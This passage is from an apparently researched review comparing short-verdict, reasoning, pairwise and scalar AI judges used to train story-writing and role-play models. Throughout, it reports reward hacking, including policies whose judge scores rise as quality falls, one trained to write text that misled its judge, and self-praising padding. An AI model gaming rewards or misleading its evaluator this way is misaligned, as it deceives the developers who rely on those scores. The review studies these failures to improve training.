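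The policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peaks, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with short-verdict judges. The average gap between the two groups' final versions was therefore nearly 200 points.

In one example of such a decline, a 4B policy's rating from the reference evaluator fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the 4B reasoning judge training it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two scales are separate, but ratings moving in opposite directions are the usual warning sign of reward hacking. At step 460, the reference evaluator gave a higher rating, 542, to a policy trained with the original version of the same judge, which was only prompted.

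Accuracy still mattered when the differences were large. Training a 4B judge on preferences raised the peak rating of its policy from 476 to 961 for short verdicts and from 542 to 803 for reasoning. Larger judges also helped. With a 4B policy, the peak rating was 1,488 under the 4B short-verdict judge and 1,719 under the 14B one. (These two figures come from a different fit, so they aren't comparable with the 961.)

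In a formula fitted to all 16 runs, each doubling of the judge's size is associated with 136 more points for short-verdict judges and 116 for reasoning judges, measured on the five best snapshots. The average advantage of short verdicts is smaller, at 107 points. The formula has six coefficients for only 16 runs, so these figures roughly describe the experiment and are not predictions. They suggest that a developer might gain as much from using the compute saved by short verdicts to run a larger judge as from the short verdicts themselves.

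### A judge that became more accurate and less useful

Comparing two versions of the same judge avoids confounding accuracy with whether a judge reasons or gives a short verdict. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of the 4B reasoning judge every 50 GRPO steps and used them to train policies. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300. The policy trained with the step-250 copy was rated higher than the one trained with the more accurate step-300 copy.

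This is a single reversal between neighbouring copies of the judge, in an experiment with 40,000 prompts instead of the 90,000 in the main runs. It's a reason to test several versions of a judge in short training runs, but it doesn't show that training a judge beyond 79% accuracy is generally harmful.

The DPO formula offers a possible explanation, because it shows why some mistakes affect the policy more than others. For a pair of stories, let Δ be the increase in the better story's log-probability since the start of training, minus the increase in the worse story's. Correct verdicts lead DPO to raise Δ. If the judge names the wrong winner, the gradient of the penalty changes by

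gradient(wrong verdict) − gradient(correct verdict) = β × gradient(Δ)

The gradient of Δ depends on how the two stories differ. It is small when they are nearly identical, so a wrong verdict has little effect. If they differ mainly in one feature, a wrong verdict pushes the policy towards the worse story's version of that feature. A few mistakes in the same direction can therefore outweigh many random ones. Raychev and colleagues present the equation only as a possible explanation, because they lacked the measurements to test it.

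### How far the ratings can be trusted

The judges that agreed with the evaluator more often on Reddit stories usually trained policies that it rated lower. Because the same evaluator supplied both the accuracy labels and the policy ratings, this mismatch is informative even if the evaluator judges quality poorly. But it shows that short-verdict judges train better writers only if the evaluator is also a good judge of the policies' stories.

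One reason to doubt this is that the evaluator is itself a short-verdict Qwen3 model trained by SFT, like the judges that came out ahead. Raychev and colleagues suggest that as the policy's stories become less like Reddit fiction, trained judges may revert to the preferences of the models they started from. The evaluator and the short-verdict judges might then agree because of their common origin, regardless of the stories' quality. The researchers propose comparing the evaluator with the model it was trained from on stories from early and late in training, but have not done so.

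A small check with another judge gave a much weaker result. Raychev and colleagues took the highest-rated snapshots from two of the settings and had Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, compare 40 pairs of stories from each. It preferred the short-verdict policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%).

| Setting | Win chance implied by the reference evaluator | Wins according to the second judge | 95% interval |
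|---|---|---|---|
| 4B policy, 4B judge | 69% | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 28.5% to 57.8% |
| 4B policy, 14B judge | 82% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 47.0% to 75.8% |

In both settings, the second judge's interval lies below the figure implied by the Elo gap. The short-verdict policies may still be better, but this judge's verdicts don't show the large advantage found with the reference evaluator. The check has its own weaknesses, since the second judge is also a Qwen3 model that gives short verdicts, it received each pair in only one order, and its instructions listed criteria, such as originality and coherence, that the reference evaluator's did not. No people rated the stories in either evaluation.

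Highly rated policies also wrote repetitively. At its peak, the 4B policy trained with the 4B short-verdict judge opened 94% of its stories with the same line. A reader who asked for two stories would notice this at once, but a judge that compares two stories written for one prompt can't detect it because it isn't given the policy's stories for other prompts. The policy trained with the reasoning judge repeated lines less often, though its stories also converged in style. Neither the reference evaluator's ratings nor the 42 wins out of 80 measure this loss of variety.

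The experiment also can't separate the effects of written reasoning from those of the training method. The main comparison did not include the one reasoning judge trained by imitation, which was 18 points less accurate than the GRPO version.

Random variation is another concern, because each combination of policy and judge had only one training run. The intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they don't measure how much a second run might differ. Ratings also sometimes jumped between snapshots. The policy trained with the untrained reasoning judge went from 414 at step 450 to 542 at step 460, a change as large as the average gap between the two kinds of judge. The highest of 47 such ratings overstates a policy's quality, so the average of the five best snapshots is a useful second measure.

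The main runs used a single value of β, 0.02. In a separate test with a short-verdict judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122. There was no such test with a reasoning judge, so another value of β might widen or narrow the gap.

### Rewarding the judge's reasons as well as its verdict

Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO, rewarding them only for their verdicts. They suggest that the judges may have learned chains of thought that lead to correct verdicts on Reddit stories but become unreliable on the policy's stories. They did not test this. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the same weakness in other reasoning judges and found a way to reduce it.

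Wang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained two pairwise judges from the same model. Each lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives a verdict. The training data came from HelpSteer3, a collection of preferences on general conversation, programming, science and multilingual tasks, in which annotators also explained their choices. One judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The other received

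R = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (average precision of the reasons)

To calculate average precision, another language model matches the judge's reasons with the annotators' reasons, using each reason at most once. Suppose the annotators gave two reasons for preferring a story, and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. The precision is 1/1 after the first reason and 2/3 after the third. Adding these and dividing by two, the number of reasons the annotators gave, gives 0.83. If the second and third reasons match instead, the result is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. The reward is therefore higher when the matching reasons come first. If the judge reaches the wrong verdict, the reward is zero. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

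A judge rewarded only for its verdicts can learn to pick the right story while its reasoning gets worse. On creative writing, the judge recovered 24% of the annotators' reasons before training, 17% after training on verdicts alone, and 25% after training on both verdicts and reasons. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% before training to 62% after training on verdicts alone, but fell to almost zero after training on both.

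Wang and colleagues then used each judge to train the same policy for 90 steps and tested the results on Arena-Hard V2.

| Version of the policy | Creative writing | Difficult requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.1 | 12.6 |
| Trained with the judge rewarded for verdicts | 62.0 | 19.1 |
| Trained with the judge rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 69.1 | 21.2 |

The seven-point difference on creative writing is well outside the benchmark's margins of error, which are below two points. But those margins don't cover variation between training runs, and a language model scored the stories. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to requirements in the prompts, such as strict word limits or elements a story must include, which a less thorough judge may fail to check. The gain may therefore come more from following instructions closely than from better prose.

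In this experiment, the judge that trained the better writer was also more accurate on general benchmarks. It scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning and knowledge tasks, compared with 75.7% for the other judge. During training, however, the two judges earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts, so a developer who looked only at those rewards would have missed the difference on new tasks.

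Both of these judges write out their reasons, so the result doesn't contradict the advantage of short verdicts in the Qwen3 experiment. It suggests that reasoning judges can do better than those trained only on verdicts. Comparing a short-verdict model with a judge rewarded for its reasons would be more informative, but it would require annotators' explanations as well as their choices, and Reddit votes don't include explanations.

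### A prompted judge for Chinese greetings

The best evidence for a prompted judge comes from much shorter writing. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival or the purchase of a new car. They used GRPO with two different rewards.

One reward came from a scalar reward model trained on 7,896 preference pairs. To label the pairs, several prompted models argued for and against each greeting, and then another model decided. The other reward came from a prompted judge that marks a greeting as good (1) or bad (0) according to written principles. Wei and colleagues refined those principles by having another model write bad greetings that were hard to recognise and revising the judge's instructions when it made mistakes. Both rewards are pointwise,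 so the experiment doesn't test comparing responses in pairs.

Trained evaluators then scored the greetings on language, creativity, emotion, cultural fit and content. The table shows the percentage that reached an acceptable overall score.

| Training | Frequent requests | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 53.8 |
| SFT only | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| Prompted judge, without SFT | 95.0 | 92.4 |
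| Reward model, without SFT | Training failed | Training failed |
| Prompted judge, after SFT | 93.0 | 90.2 |
| Reward model, after SFT | 94.6 | 91.2 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the prompted judge is better because it produced the highest score in each column. Its lead over the reward model is only 0.4 percentage points on frequent requests and 1.2 on ordinary ones. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests samples of 500 greetings, so the smaller lead would amount to two greetings. The evaluators' average creativity scores differ more clearly, at 2.65 with the prompted judge and 2.42 with the reward model on a scale from 1 to 3.

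But these policies started from different models. When both started from the fine-tuned model, the policy trained with the reward model led by 1.6 and 1.0 points and scored slightly higher on creativity, 2.42 compared with 2.35. The prompted judge has a clearer advantage in practice, because it could train the original model directly, without SFT, while training that model with the reward model did not converge.

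The experiment can't show whether the more accurate of the two judges trained the better writer. The prompted judge correctly classified 85.5% of 2,000 greetings, which were labelled based on how often users clicked on and copied them. The group of models that labelled the preference pairs scored 87.6%, but Wei and colleagues report no accuracy for the reward model trained on those labels. One advantage of the greetings study over the other training experiments here is that people rated what the trained policies wrote.

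### Rewards that separate the responses

The greeting judge's simple verdict has a drawback that static accuracy doesn't measure. The judge rated 96.6% of the best policy's greetings for frequent requests as good. If the policy wrote eight greetings per request, each with that chance of passing, all eight would pass about 76% of the time. The eight rewards would then be equal, and the policy would learn nothing from the judge, even if every verdict were correct.

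Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured how often a judge gives identical rewards to different answers to the same question. They trained small models to answer questions on medicine and science. The models wrote eight answers to each question, and a judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. For each group of eight, they counted the pairs of answers with identical rewards. If six answers receive 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs (54%) are tied. They also counted the groups in which all eight rewards were equal.

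One experiment compared having the judge mark each criterion true or false with having it rate each one from 0 to 10. Two answers might both be marked "true" for clarity but receive ratings of 6 and 9, which lets GRPO favour the clearer one. Ratings reduced ties in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Training with ratings also produced the better policy in 10 of 16 test-set comparisons, as scored by a larger language model.

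The advantage of ratings depended on the judge. With GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two judges, ratings trained a better policy than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, although the ratings were less accurate in all four settings tested. With the weaker Qwen2.5-3B, ratings did better in only three of eight. The accuracy figures are only roughly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues checked true-or-false verdicts against a majority vote of three stronger models and ratings against those models' average score. Many differences between the trained policies were also small. On one medical test, for example, the scores were 0.164 and 0.158.

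Fewer ties don't guarantee better training. A judge that assigned random numbers would almost never produce a tie, but the policy would learn only noise. In one of Zhang and colleagues' medical runs, a judge that gave only a verdict produced ties in 69% of pairs, compared with 35% when it wrote a critique first. The resulting policies scored almost the same: 0.262 and 0.261 on one test, and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other. The policy apparently learned enough from the groups that did contain differences.

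The same experiments also vary whether and when the judge writes a critique, without retraining it. The judge trained the better policy in 8 of 16 comparisons when it gave only a verdict and in 7 when it wrote a critique first, with one tie. Writing the critique after the verdict worked best overall, scoring highest in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it, which can't happen if the verdict comes first. These results concern factual answers and explicit criteria, so they may not carry over to fiction.

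Training a judge by GRPO also requires differences within a group. To reduce position bias, Raychev and colleagues gave their reasoning judges an extra reward for correct verdicts on pairs that they usually judged correctly in both orders. But this bonus doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group, for example turning rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 into 2, 2, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling, so the advantages stayed the same and the bonus had virtually no effect on training.

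Win rates from a consistent ranking avoid such ties, even among stories that would all pass a true-or-false test. In online DPO with two stories per prompt, a pair is effectively tied when the judge picks a different story after their order is swapped. Raychev and colleagues discarded these pairs, so each judge affected which pairs the policy learned from as well as which story won. They don't report how many pairs they discarded for each kind of judge. The short-verdict judges may therefore have trained higher-rated policies partly because they left a different selection of pairs to train on.

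## Evidence from role-play dialogue

The training experiments so far used stories, greetings and factual answers, which a model writes in one go. In role-play, the model plays a character and replies to a user turn by turn. Several developers train models on role-play alongside fiction, but a single reply in a long conversation is harder to judge than a finished story.

Suppose a user asks a model to play Ines, a blunt lighthouse keeper in 1890 who trusts nobody. Early in the conversation, Ines mentions that a storm has smashed her only boat. Twenty turns later, the user asks her to row them to the mainland. One reply is "Of course! I'd be delighted to take you. The boat is ready, and the sea is beautiful at this hour." Another is "In what? You saw the wreck. Sit down and eat." The first reply contradicts both Ines's character and the loss of her boat, but a judge that read only the last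 message would probably choose it because it is fluent, friendly and helpful. To notice the contradictions, the judge has to check the reply against the persona and what Ines said about the boat twenty turns earlier.

*HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on role-play training from Fudan University and the Chinese developer MiniMax, reports that general models often start to mix up the characters' relationships or contradict established details at around the twentieth turn. Users' tastes also differ. One user might enjoy Ines's rudeness, while another who wants company might find it cold. Even two experts who judged the same pairs of replies for the paper agreed only 84% of the time.

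Because the context is long, including a second reply for comparison adds relatively little to the judge's input. If the persona and conversation take up 2,500 tokens and each reply takes 100, a pointwise judge processes 2,600 tokens per call and a pairwise judge processes 2,700, or 4% more. In the earlier example with 1,000-token stories, the pairwise judge processed 83% more.

### How often existing judges pick the better reply

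*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for role-play judges. Each item contains a persona, a conversation and two candidates for the final message. The better replies came from novels, films and television scripts. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rephrased them so that their style wouldn't give them away, and wrote alternatives. Three annotators then compared the replies, keeping a pair only if one reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in the others. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, only 172 passed the filtering.

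The benchmark, RoleRMBench, covers seven capabilities. The table shows how often each judge picked the better reply, and its averages are over 17 existing reward models. RoleRM is the reward model that Ding and colleagues trained.

| Capability | What a good reply does | Average of existing reward models | GPT-4o | RoleRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Starts a story, advances it and works in the user's ideas | 60% | 67% | 91% |
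| Scene transition | Moves smoothly to another time or place | 64% | 68% | 91% |
| Role consistency | Keeps the character's identity, tone and worldview | 57% | 67% | 80% |
| Instruction following | Does what the user asks, or refuses in character | 63% | 71% | 94% |
| Safety | Avoids unsafe content without leaving the role | 65% | 79% | 92% |
| Multi-turn coherence | Fits what happened in earlier turns | 62% | 67% | 83% |
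| Attractiveness | Holds the user's interest | 61% | 68% | 88% |

The best existing reward model averaged 70.6%, and two of the 17 averaged below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the prompted judges, GPT-4o averaged 69.1%, GPT-5 67.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 65.2%. The annotators disagreed on only 2.8% of pairs after the rephrasing, so ambiguous pairs don't explain these low scores.

Ding and colleagues single out narrative as the weakest area, but existing reward models did even worse on role consistency, the capability a judge needs to reject the friendly version of Ines. Judging by the scores, each capability was tested on only 50 to 71 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 12 points. The benchmark therefore shows that existing judges are weak at role-play, but it can't reliably rank the better ones.

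### Turning rankings into a reward model

RoleRM averaged 88.3%, about 18 points above the best existing reward model. The paper's figure of "over 24%" is the relative improvement. RoleRM started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so its advantage doesn't come from size.

Ding and colleagues call their training method "continuous implicit preferences". Annotators read a persona and conversation, then rank five candidate replies from best to worst without scoring them. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and train the model with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each pair records only which reply won, but the resulting scores are continuous because the formula has to place all five replies on a single scale. For example, if each reply has a 73% chance of beating the next, neighbouring scores are one point apart, and the first reply should beat the fifth 98% of the time.

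There are several ways to split a ranking of A, B, C, D and E:

- Neighbouring replies only, such as A over B and B over C, for a total of four pairs.
- The best reply over all the others and all the others over the worst, for seven pairs.
- Every possible combination, for ten pairs.

Training on neighbouring replies didn't converge reliably. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the weak signal from replies that differ only slightly, which annotators are also more likely to rank in the wrong order. The other two methods worked better, and training became more stable after the team removed pairs that annotators were uncertain about. The team trained the final model on about 205,000 human-labelled pairs, plus other role-play and general preference data.

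Some of RoleRM's gain probably comes from training on data similar to the test data. The training and test examples are separate, but both come partly from the same datasets and were labelled using similar criteria. The labels also reflect a particular taste, since the guidelines penalise verbose replies, typically those over about 80 words.

RoleRM is a scalar reward model, so its success supports training on role-play preferences but doesn't show that comparing two replies works better than scoring each one separately. Ding and colleagues did not use RoleRM to train a role-play policy.

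### A short verdict in both orders

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained role-play policies in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*. Their method, PPR-GDE, uses a general-purpose judge whose verdict is one fixed sentence naming the better reply.

The policy writes eight replies to each prompt, and the algorithm divides them at random into four pairs. The judge compares each pair in both orders, which takes eight calls. If the two verdicts conflict, the algorithm drops both replies. Each remaining reply receives

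reward = R_pair + λ × R_div

A losing reply receives an R_pair of −γ, where γ is a constant. A winning reply receives γ times the length of the shortest winner, divided by its own length. If γ is 1 and the shortest winner has 100 tokens, that reply receives 1 and a winner of 200 tokens receives 0.5. The second term, R_div, rewards variety. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the algorithm measures how far the reply lies from the average of its subgroup. The most distant reply receives 1 and the closest 0, unless all the distances are nearly equal, in which case every reply receives 0. The weight λ ranged from 0 to 1 in the experiments, so with γ at 1, an unusual reply that loses its comparison can't earn more than one that wins. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages.

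Cao and colleagues compared PPR-GDE with PPO and GRPO, for which a prompted judge scored each reply from 0 to 5 without explanation. They also tested PPR-GDE with each of its parts removed in turn. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the largest of three small policies. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 5, and the last column counts clusters of replies with similar meanings.

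| Training | Character's style | Character's knowledge | General answer quality | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 4.20 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| PPO, pointwise scores | 4.71 | 4.72 | 2.74 | 1.54 |
| GRPO, pointwise scores | 4.88 | 4.79 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| Pointwise scores and diversity reward | 4.22 | 4.32 | 2.72 | 7.67 |
| Pairwise verdicts only | 4.97 | 4.90 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| PPR-GDE | 4.99 | 4.93 | 2.60 | 2.27 |

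The fairest test of pairwise judging compares ordinary GRPO with the version that uses only pairwise verdicts. The pairwise version scored about 0.1 higher on style and knowledge and 0.3 higher on general answers. Some of this gain may come from judging each pair in both orders, dropping inconsistent pairs and favouring shorter winners.

Replacing pairwise verdicts with pointwise scores lowered the style score from 4.99 to 4.22, and Cao and colleagues conclude from this that pairwise verdicts are critical. But ordinary GRPO also used pointwise scores and reached 4.88, so the fall came from combining those scores with the diversity reward. One possible reason is that the pointwise judge gives only whole numbers, so when most replies in a group earn the same score, the diversity reward alone determines which of them training favours.

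The diversity reward limited the loss of variety, a problem that also affected the story-writing policies of Raychev and colleagues. Across the three policies, PPR-GDE produced 15% to 47% more clusters than GRPO, but still fewer than the untrained models. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower quality of general answers to the diversity reward. The reward may contribute, but ordinary GRPO scored even lower without it.

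No people rated the replies, and one of the paper's examples shows why that matters. A user asks the Tang dynasty poet Li Bai what brings warmth and comfort. The policy trained with GRPO answers in one line about home, friends and poetry. The policy trained with PPR-GDE gives a long speech with stage directions about raising a cup, and repeats the Chinese for "that is spring" five times. Cao and colleagues present the speech as more faithful to the character. Other readers might find it overdone, and it would probably be penalised for length under the RoleRM guidelines.

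The evidence on long conversations is weaker still. The judge compared answers to a single question, so it never checked a reply against many earlier turns. In a separate test of multi-turn consistency, PPR-GDE scored only 0.02 to 0.18 points higher than GRPO on a five-point scale across all three policies. The reward model that scored this test comes from CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play benchmark, and picked the better reply in only 61% of RoleRMBench pairs.

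### A judge that writes its own criteria

Du and colleagues chose the opposite design, a 32-billion-parameter pairwise reward model that writes principles suited to the scene, analyses both replies against them, and then names a winner or declares a tie. For Ines, it might write that a good reply should stay guarded and take the wreck into account.

This judge was trained on pairs of replies that a stronger model had labelled using 51 expert-edited principles. Like the writing judge of Jia and colleagues, it was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. During policy training, the judge compares each new reply with one from a frozen copy of the policy from before its reinforcement learning. The new reply earns 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Before each reply, the policy writes a hidden plan that is not shown to the judge.

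Du and colleagues tested four versions of the judge on 4,739 pairs labelled by experts.

| Version of the judge | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Fixed principles, pointwise, no chain of thought | 60% |
| Principles for each case, pointwise, no chain of thought | 86% |
| Principles for each case, pairwise, no chain of thought | 88% |
| Principles for each case, pairwise, with chain of thought | 93% |

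Writing principles for each case added 26 points, the chain of thought added 5, and comparing two replies added 2. The chain-of-thought result is the closest in role-play to a direct test of written reasoning, but the version without a chain of thought still used principles written for the case, so it wasn't an ordinary short-verdict model. The 93% score also exceeds the 84% agreement between two experts, which Du and colleagues describe as an approximate ceiling. The test pairs may have been easier. In another of their experiments, the judge scored 74% on 800 comparisons.

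That experiment showed that a judge's detailed written analysis can do little more than repeat its overall verdict under each principle. When the training data were unbalanced, the judge increasingly picked one reply as the winner on every principle, and the share of analyses that credited each reply with at least one win fell from 18% to 6%. With balanced data, that share stayed at around 70%. Balancing also raised accuracy from 69.9% to 74.0%, though that difference is within the margin of error.

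The policy started from Qwen3-32B and improved on two benchmarks, both scored by language models. On CoSER, which tests 20-round conversations based on novels, its score rose from 22.9 to 50.9 after it was trained to imitate example dialogues, and then to 53.1 with reinforcement learning. Only the last 2.2 points can be attributed to the reward model. On MiniMax's own benchmark of 100-turn conversations, reinforcement learning raised the score more, from 58.4 to 65.7.

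Most of the gain on MiniMax's benchmark came from less repetition and fewer logical errors and inconsistencies. The score for staying in character barely changed, from 69.4 to 69.0, and the score for avoiding abrupt plot shifts fell from 75.6 to 69.1. On CoSER, however, character fidelity rose from 49.8 to 52.8. The judge evidently helped the policy write better conversations, but the evidence that it helped the policy stay in character is mixed.

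To preserve variety, Du and colleagues rewrote the examples that the policy imitated before reinforcement learning so that they mixed thoughts, actions and speech in different orders. The most common order then accounted for about half of the policy's replies during training, compared with 96% by step 50 without the varied examples. This measures variety of structure, while the clusters in the PPR-GDE experiments measure variety of meaning.

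*R4* (Wang, 2026) lets both a reasoning reward model and the policy it trains look up information. Wang reports gains in persona fidelity, narrative coherence and emotional expression.

### The missing comparison

No study appears to have trained two copies of a role-play policy, one with a short-verdict judge and one with a reasoning judge, while keeping everything else the same. Cao and colleagues used short verdicts in every run, and Du and colleagues trained their policy only with a reasoning judge. Their results aren't comparable because the policies differ at least tenfold in size and the researchers used different data and benchmarks.

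Adding a chain of thought raised accuracy from 88% to 93%, which favours reasoning, but this is only static accuracy. In the story experiment by Raychev and colleagues, reasoning judges also had higher static accuracy, yet they usually trained lower-rated policies. The evidence for switching to short-verdict pairwise models in role-play therefore comes from reports by developers such as the Nanbeige team and from results on story writing, where the judge has no persona or earlier turns to check.

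## Do short-verdict pairwise models resist reward hacking?

The Nanbeige team reported that its short-verdict pairwise model strongly resists reward hacking, but published no test of this. There are reasons to expect some resistance, but there is a serious objection to each. Two groups have trained policies with such models and checked the results against a reference evaluator, and their findings conflict.

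### What would count as resistance

A judge resists hacking if the reward and an independent measure of quality both rise during training. Requiring the reward to rise rules out judges that pick winners at random, which a policy can neither exploit nor learn from. Win rates within a rollout group always average one half, so a developer who uses them as the reward has to check for a rise by tracking wins against a fixed opponent.

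Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give an example of reward hacking in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to write stories, with the scalar reward model from *LitBench* as the judge. The reward kept rising over 200 steps, but the policy's score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a benchmark judged by a language model, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8.

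Resistance also has to be judged against an alternative, because a short-verdict pairwise model might resist hacking better than a scalar reward model and worse than a reasoning judge, or the reverse. The Nanbeige team compared its model with general-purpose judges that write a long chain of thought. Training length matters too. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, larger short-verdict judges delayed hacking but did not prevent it, so a team that stopped training early could have mistaken the delay for resistance.

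### No absolute score to inflate

A scalar reward model's score has no upper limit, whereas a pairwise model's probability can't exceed 1. Xu and colleagues therefore expect a policy to gain little by exaggerating a feature that already wins comparisons.

However, a sigmoid would give a scalar score the same limit, and the protection is weaker in GRPO. Once a pointwise judge gives every story in a group its top score, it stops influencing the policy, but a pairwise judge that has to name a winner will usually still rank some stories above others. Training then reinforces whatever distinguishes the higher-ranked stories, even if they are no better than the rest.

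### Flaws that both stories share

Suppose a pairwise judge overvalues stories that end with a moral. Its preference might follow

logit P(A beats B) = q(A) − q(B) + b [m(A) − m(B)]

Here q is the quality of a story, m is 1 if the story ends with a moral and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the undeserved bonus for a moral. If both stories have a moral, the bonus cancels and the comparison depends only on quality. A scalar reward model would give both stories an inflated score.

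But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the same bonus in a scalar score, so pairwise judging adds no protection of this kind.

Cancelling the bonus also doesn't remove the moral from the stories. The table shows what happens to eight equally good stories if the judge prefers a story with a moral to one without 80% of the time. Each story's reward is its average probability of beating the other seven.

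| Stories with a moral | Reward with a moral | Reward without | Advantage with a moral | Advantage without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0.50 | – | 0 | – |

Training favours stories with a moral until every story has one. After that, comparisons within the group cannot discourage morals, however much readers dislike them. A scalar reward model that gave morals any fixed bonus would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the bonus.

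The argument is even weaker for the Nanbeige team's design, in which a stronger model writes the reference before training. A habit the policy picks up during training won't be in that reference, so the bonus doesn't cancel in the comparison. In the example, adding a moral would raise the average reward against an equally good reference without one from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the stories would be no better.

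Some flaws are visible only when comparing responses to different prompts. A story about a galactic empire may be a good answer to one prompt, but by the end of training in the experiment by Baldo and colleagues, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic". Their judge scored one story at a time. A pairwise judge also misses this kind of repetition, as the shared opening line in the experiment by Raychev and colleagues showed.

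### No written reasoning to mislead

A response that confidently asserts its own merits can influence a reasoning judge's critique, because the judge bases the critique on that response. A short-verdict model writes no critique, so a response can't influence its verdict in this way.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed this weakness in a reasoning judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a policy to solve mathematics problems, using a smaller general-purpose model to judge whether each answer was right. They used the known answers only to measure how well training worked. The policy learned to write text that misled the judge, which increasingly repeated the policy's steps and accepted claims that the policy hadn't justified.

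However, a short-verdict model reads the same text and can also be misled by it. When Kenton and colleagues turned off their judge's chain of thought and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, the policy hacked it faster. Although this judge was prompted rather than trained and assessed one solution at a time, the result suggests that removing the reasoning is not enough to make a judge harder to exploit.

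Developers also lose a source of warnings when a model doesn't write out its reasoning. In the run with the unrestricted judge, the judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer who read them could have noticed the problem without knowing the correct answers. But written reasons are imperfect evidence. Wang and colleagues found that judges rewarded only for their verdicts can pick the right response while giving worse reasons.

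Zhipu AI considers generative reward models harder to exploit, but such models may or may not write out their reasoning, so this view doesn't establish whether short-verdict models resist reward hacking.

### Less self-explanation in *Writing-Zero*

Jia and colleagues measured two common forms of reward hacking, excessive length and notes in which the policy explains or praises its own text. From the same base model, they trained one policy with a scalar reward model and another with their pairwise model. The table also includes a fine-tuned model that had no reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't give a unit for the lengths. The last two columns show scores on WritingBench and on 211 in-house prompts. A separate reward model trained on human annotations scored the responses to the in-house prompts.

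| Policy | Average length | Average self-explanation | WritingBench | In-house prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the scalar reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Trained with the pairwise model | 1,292 | 58 | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned only | 1,251 | 125 | 8.56 | 3.31 |

Self-explanation made up 22% of the average response from the policy trained with the scalar model, compared with 4% for the policy trained with the pairwise model and 10% for the fine-tuned model. Some of the scalar-trained policy's responses had degenerated into gibberish early in training. On fixed pairs, the pairwise model was less accurate than the scalar model, scoring 57.5% versus 64.7% on cultural and creative writing and 54.8% versus 62.8% on everyday texts such as messages to friends.

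This is good evidence that one training method produced less padding than another, but it doesn't show that short verdicts reduce padding, because the pairwise model writes principles and a critique before it scores the two texts. The scalar model also learned from about 200,000 preference pairs, while the pairwise model's training drew on about 10,000 filtered writing pairs. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with the scalar model and BRPO with the pairwise one.

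When both policies started from a fine-tuned model, the pairwise-trained policy's advantage on the in-house prompts shrank from 1.01 points to 0.24. People who compared the two policies on 166 prompts preferred the pairwise-trained one 28 times and the scalar-trained one 18 times, and rated the other 120 pairs equal. If the policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding the collapse that the scalar reward model caused when training started from the base model. Similarly, when Wei and colleagues worked on Chinese greetings, training with a scalar reward model failed without prior fine-tuning.

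*UniCreative* states that comparing responses reduces reward hacking, including the tendency to write too much. Its main experiments don't test this, because they include no policy trained with a scalar reward. For long texts, they show that reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100. This gain doesn't show that the policy avoided hacking, because WritingBench gave its highest score to the policy that had been reduced to gibberish.

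The reward in *UniCreative* also includes penalties that make it hard to isolate the effect of the pairwise comparison on length. A response earns 2 points for winning its comparison and −2 for losing, but a short text that runs over its length limit can lose up to 5. An overlong greeting that wins can therefore earn less than a concise one that loses. If the policy's greetings stay short, the penalty may be the reason. The judge also uses criteria written for each request, so even a successful test wouldn't have isolated the effect of a short verdict.

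### Testing a short-verdict pairwise judge

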